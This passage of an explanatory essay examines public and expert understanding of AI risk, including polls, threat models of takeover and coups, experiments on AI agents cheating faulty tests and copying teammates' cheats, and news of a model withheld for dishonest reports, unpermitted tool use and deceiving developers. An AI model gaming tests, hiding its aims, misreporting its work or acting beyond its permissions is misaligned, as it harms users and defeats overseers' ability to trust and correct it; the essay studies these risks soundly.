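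This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. But critics such as those discussed by Swoboda and colleagues are often more concerned with how governments, funders and newspapers divide their attention, which an online experiment cannot measure. A minister with limited time for AI may have to choose one issue, even if voters can worry about several.

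Hoes and Gilardi also found that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so respondents could evidently tell the two kinds of harm apart. The experiments did not test whether they could also tell an intelligence explosion from a misaligned machine, because the headlines were grouped by the size and timing of the harm.

### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

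Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

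Coxon's accusation links self-improvement to superintelligence and then to danger, but skips the step about goals. Much of the coverage that followed focused on the estimated odds. SmarterArticles opened with Hubinger's estimate, and the Russian state agency Sputnik reduced the story to two Anthropic employees' belief that there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. A figure like this is easy to repeat, but it does not explain how people would die. These are only a few of many reports, and others may have explained more.

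Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small risk and 7% none. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined the first two groups and described them as fearful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported more carefully that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

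This 63% isn't comparable with the 53% who told Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, because a person can see a moderate risk of something unlikely. Only about a quarter of voters polled by The Argument in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause extinction, so differences between polls can be far larger than any effect of one resignation.

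Questions that stayed the same are more useful. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and in September 53% did, so this opinion barely changed despite the uproar over extinction.

Awareness of extinction risk from AI had also been rising before Coxon resigned. The Existential Risk Observatory repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, without mentioning AI. The share who named it rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's news about rogue agents caused the latest rise, though it calls its method rough. It also counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, so the figures can include people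 who expect something like the plot of *The Terminator*.

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could watch the same films and use the same chatbots, so neither films nor AI progress alone can explain why only liberals became more concerned. The source of the warnings may be part of the reason, since Engagious found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

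Ten days after the resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That wording is closer to misalignment than most poll questions get, but it could describe a machine that hates people as easily as one that follows a badly written instruction.

### An experiment on blending

None of these experiments compared explanations that differed only in the ideas they contained. Researchers therefore cannot use them to separate the effect of blending the ideas from the effects of films, famous people's warnings or AI progress. A randomised experiment that made this comparison could separate them.

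Researchers would write two explanations with the same length, author's name and closing warning. One would describe only misalignment, using the example of the coding agent that changes its tests and a more capable successor that hides what it has done. The other would tell the combined story, from faster chips through an intelligence explosion to machines that turn against people. Half the readers of each explanation would then read an accurate article about slowing progress in chips, and the other half would read an article about gardening.

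Finally, everyone would rate how likely it is that an AI agent already in use will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. If the chip article lowered this rating only among readers of the combined story, that story would have led them to treat evidence against accelerating change as evidence against misalignment.

Such an experiment is affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the two effects, researchers would need about 3,100 people in four groups, roughly as many as in each of Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments. They could measure the influence of films by printing a picture of the Terminator beside half of the explanations, or the influence of celebrity by putting Musk's name on half of them. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any of the effects lasted.

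## How researchers tried to explain specific threats

A general warning, such as Hawking's remark that AI could end the human race, contains nothing specific to check. A threat model lists the steps that lead to harm. In the case of the coding agent that hides a billing fault, the company rewards passing tests, the agent can edit those tests, nobody compares the old tests with the new ones, and customers get wrong bills. Making the test files read-only would prevent this, as would having a person read the agent's changes before the company used them.

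Researchers have written similar accounts of much larger disasters, and they disagree about the cause.

### Four threat models

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence:

1. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well. They don't write its goals themselves, and they can't read them from the numbers.
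2. The resulting goals only roughly match what training rewarded. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. Companies keep making AI more capable until one system surpasses people at almost everything.
4. Resources and freedom from interference would help this system achieve almost any goal, so it hides its aims until people can no longer stop it.
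5. It uses the Earth's resources for its own ends, and everyone dies as a side effect.

Researchers can study the first two steps in existing models. The fourth is harder to test, because a system that hides its aims well looks the same as one with nothing to hide. Thorstad targets this step in his criticism of power-seeking arguments.

None of the five steps is an intelligence explosion, and according to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks a big enough leap may come without one. Soares's "sharp left turn", when a system quickly learns to apply its abilities in many fields but its alignment fails to carry over, doesn't require recursive self-improvement either.

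Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower failure. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, so Christiano expected measured results to improve while people got less of what they wanted. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime without preventing any. The agent that put a bucket over its head so that it saw no unwatered tomatoes is a small example of the same problem. At first people would notice the gap and choose better measures. But as AI systems ran more of the economy, they would also shape the reports that people rely on, until nobody could steer society any more. Christiano also described a more abrupt failure, in which training has produced some systems that seek influence for themselves, and many of them turn against people at once during a crisis.

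In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They say that governments, companies and culture serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are content, and those companies can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them. The Kaczynski passage that Joy quoted in 2000 contains a cruder version of this idea.

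People can also lose power to other people. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a leader could replace them with obedient AI systems. Or someone inside a laboratory could train systems to be secretly loyal to one person, then wait for governments and armies to adopt them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

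MacAskill's paper also argues against an "all or nothing" view of alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and lose everything or succeed and let AI solve their other problems. Some dangers may arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and people can only agree to share power before anyone has won it. A coup may even depend on AI that does what its controller wants.

| Threat model | Needs accelerating change? | Needs superintelligence? | Needs misalignment? |
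|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optimising the wrong measures | No | No, but AI must manage much of society | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, but AI must replace people in most work | No |
| Seizure of power by people who control AI | No | No, though it would make a coup easier | No |

Faster change would make all four threats harder to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions would still work at their old speed. If the events after 1925 had happened ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. But slower change would not remove any of the threats, and the last two would still be a concern even if researchers solved alignment.

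### Talking about accidents

According to AISafety.info, people who work on alignment no longer use the word "singularity" much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper whose cleaning robot appeared in the White House report, helped establish a different vocabulary. Amodei, Olah, Christiano and their colleagues wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of AI systems.

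Public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. The team argued in the paper that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that raising them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They preferred to start from practical problems with existing machine learning, which they expected to become more important as AI took on bigger roles in society.

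"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the fault arises. The objective itself may be wrong. A robot told only to clean quickly may knock over a vase (a harmful side effect) or cover up a mess so that it no longer counts (reward hacking). In other cases, the objective is right but impractical to check often. The owner can't inspect every item the robot throws away, so the robot has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not (scalable oversight). The other two problems concern learning. A robot may do damage while trying things out, or move from an office to a factory floor where its old habits are dangerous.

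Later classifications returned to extinction and specified its possible causes. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) distinguished two technical causes of misalignment. In specification gaming, the feedback is faulty and the system exploits it, as the billing agent does. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

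*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks more broadly into malicious use, competitive races, failures within organisations and rogue AI. Only the last is mainly about misalignment, so a reader can reject that category and still take the other three seriously.

The new language let researchers reproduce a fault and test fixes without first agreeing about the future, which made it more useful in the laboratory than most terms from the singularity debate. Ten years later, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cited *Concrete Problems* for the definition of reward hacking and used it in experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents.

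Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that dividing dangers into accidents and misuse hides those that arise when a technology changes people's incentives. For example, AI that makes it easier to find an enemy's nuclear missiles could tempt a government to strike first, even if every system worked as its designers intended. Gradual disempowerment also falls outside both categories, as they are usually understood.

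A different objection comes from the sharp left turn, the idea that alignment can fail just as a system becomes much more capable. If so, a fix that works on a cleaning robot may give false reassurance about a machine that can tell when it is being tested. Nobody can fully settle this before such a machine exists, but it is a good reason to repeat each test on every more capable model.

### Field's survey of experts

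Experts in AI often don't know these terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had done graduate-level work in AI, published papers on it or worked in the field. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of those who described their work, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on AI safety and 8.1% did something else. These percentages match a group of 86 people, so comparisons with safety researchers depend on only about eight people.

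| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

The last term is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field found that 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, so the abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had "heard of" it.

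An expert can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", the standard name for choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. Many of them probably do this in their work.

Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect AIs to have a drive for self-preservation and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, and many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed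 that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the link could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The link was also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so each answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

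The questionnaire used loose terms. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research, which goes beyond matching people. One statement said that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI, and 51% agreed. That wording resembles the "need for self-preservation" in Newsweek's explainer more than it resembles instrumental convergence, so the 51% may include people who expect something like an instinct.

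Respondents could also name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another said people think of evil AI when the pressing danger is unethical companies, and a third said they blame rogue AI and overlook slow harms such as inequality and fake news. One named the belief that people can just turn AI off. The answers conflicted, with one respondent naming the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans and another the belief that catastrophe is impossible. Field published only a selection of the answers, so they don't show how common each view was.

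Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including Joy's *Wired* essay, a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts rapid progress. None clearly changed participants' views. One participant compared a reading's forecast of huge improvements within a few years to Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, which is a fair objection to forecasts that extrapolate past trends.

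Field's survey shows that some people who build or study AI don't know the main arguments about it, though writers often assume that only the public confuses these ideas. Field partly shares that assumption. He suggests that public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the concern, such as the Terminator, but also that few people, even among experts, discuss the technical literature. His survey is too small to measure how confused experts are, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Still, a journalist who asks an AI researcher whether a superintelligence would protect itself may be talking to someone who has never read the argument and knows the danger mainly from films and headlines.

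### Cheating among AI agents

By 2026, researchers could explain misalignment with experiments on AI agents instead of a cleaning robot or an invented billing program. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

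When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a statement in the team's instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

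When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often when only its label changed to "accepted". The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

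Agents cheated less when an honest agent warned them. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

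Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread among released models without retraining. They don't measure how often cheating starts or spreads in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. No agent improved itself or needed abilities beyond a human programmer's. A company that tested each agent alone would have missed most of the problem.

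### GPT-6.1 Astra in the news

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to external tools and services when that might be unsafe.

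These faults resemble those of the billing agent. Zeff also reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, so its ability improved while its alignment got worse. One model can't establish a general rule, but it is a counterexample to the hope that more capable systems will automatically do more of what people want.

OpenAI already treated misalignment as an ordinary engineering risk. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra said that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", and that a model had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate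 than OpenAI's previous models. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but the institute's Robert Kirk said that the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

Most news reports on GPT-6.1 Astra covered safety tests or the model's behaviour. None of eleven headlines about the decision not to release it mentions superintelligence or a singularity, and only three name a particular fault. One is *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Another is *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which also mentions both failed evaluations in the summary under the headline. Most of the others are vaguer, like CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after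 internal safety tests* (2026).

The third, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), goes too far. The article describes misleading reports and unauthorised actions, but no cheating. "Lied" is also stronger than what Jain said, since a false report may come from an intent to deceive or just from a poor record of what happened. In either case, a user can compare the report with the log of the agent's actions.

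Hale (2026) makes a different substitution in the headline *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. "Security" suggests hackers and stolen data, so a company that read only the headline might improve its passwords and never check whether its own agent stayed within its task.

IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) is much clearer. It explains that users need more than correct answers, because they also need to know whether an agent stayed within its task and whether its description of what it did is reliable. It also notes that the reports did not connect GPT-6.1 Astra to recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had accessed American and Australian government websites. Zeff had put the decision in the context of a summer of AI systems "going rogue", a vague phrase that could mean anything from an unauthorised web search to a rebellion.

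This coverage was much closer to the facts than the stories about Hawking in 2014, probably partly because Jain had named two faults in plain words that reporters could repeat, while Hawking had given the BBC a prediction about the human race. Reporters were also writing about test results that described behaviour. The launch of GPT-6 Astra had given headline writers less specific material. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* called it "a model so powerful that we may never fully understand it", which would not help a user decide what to check.
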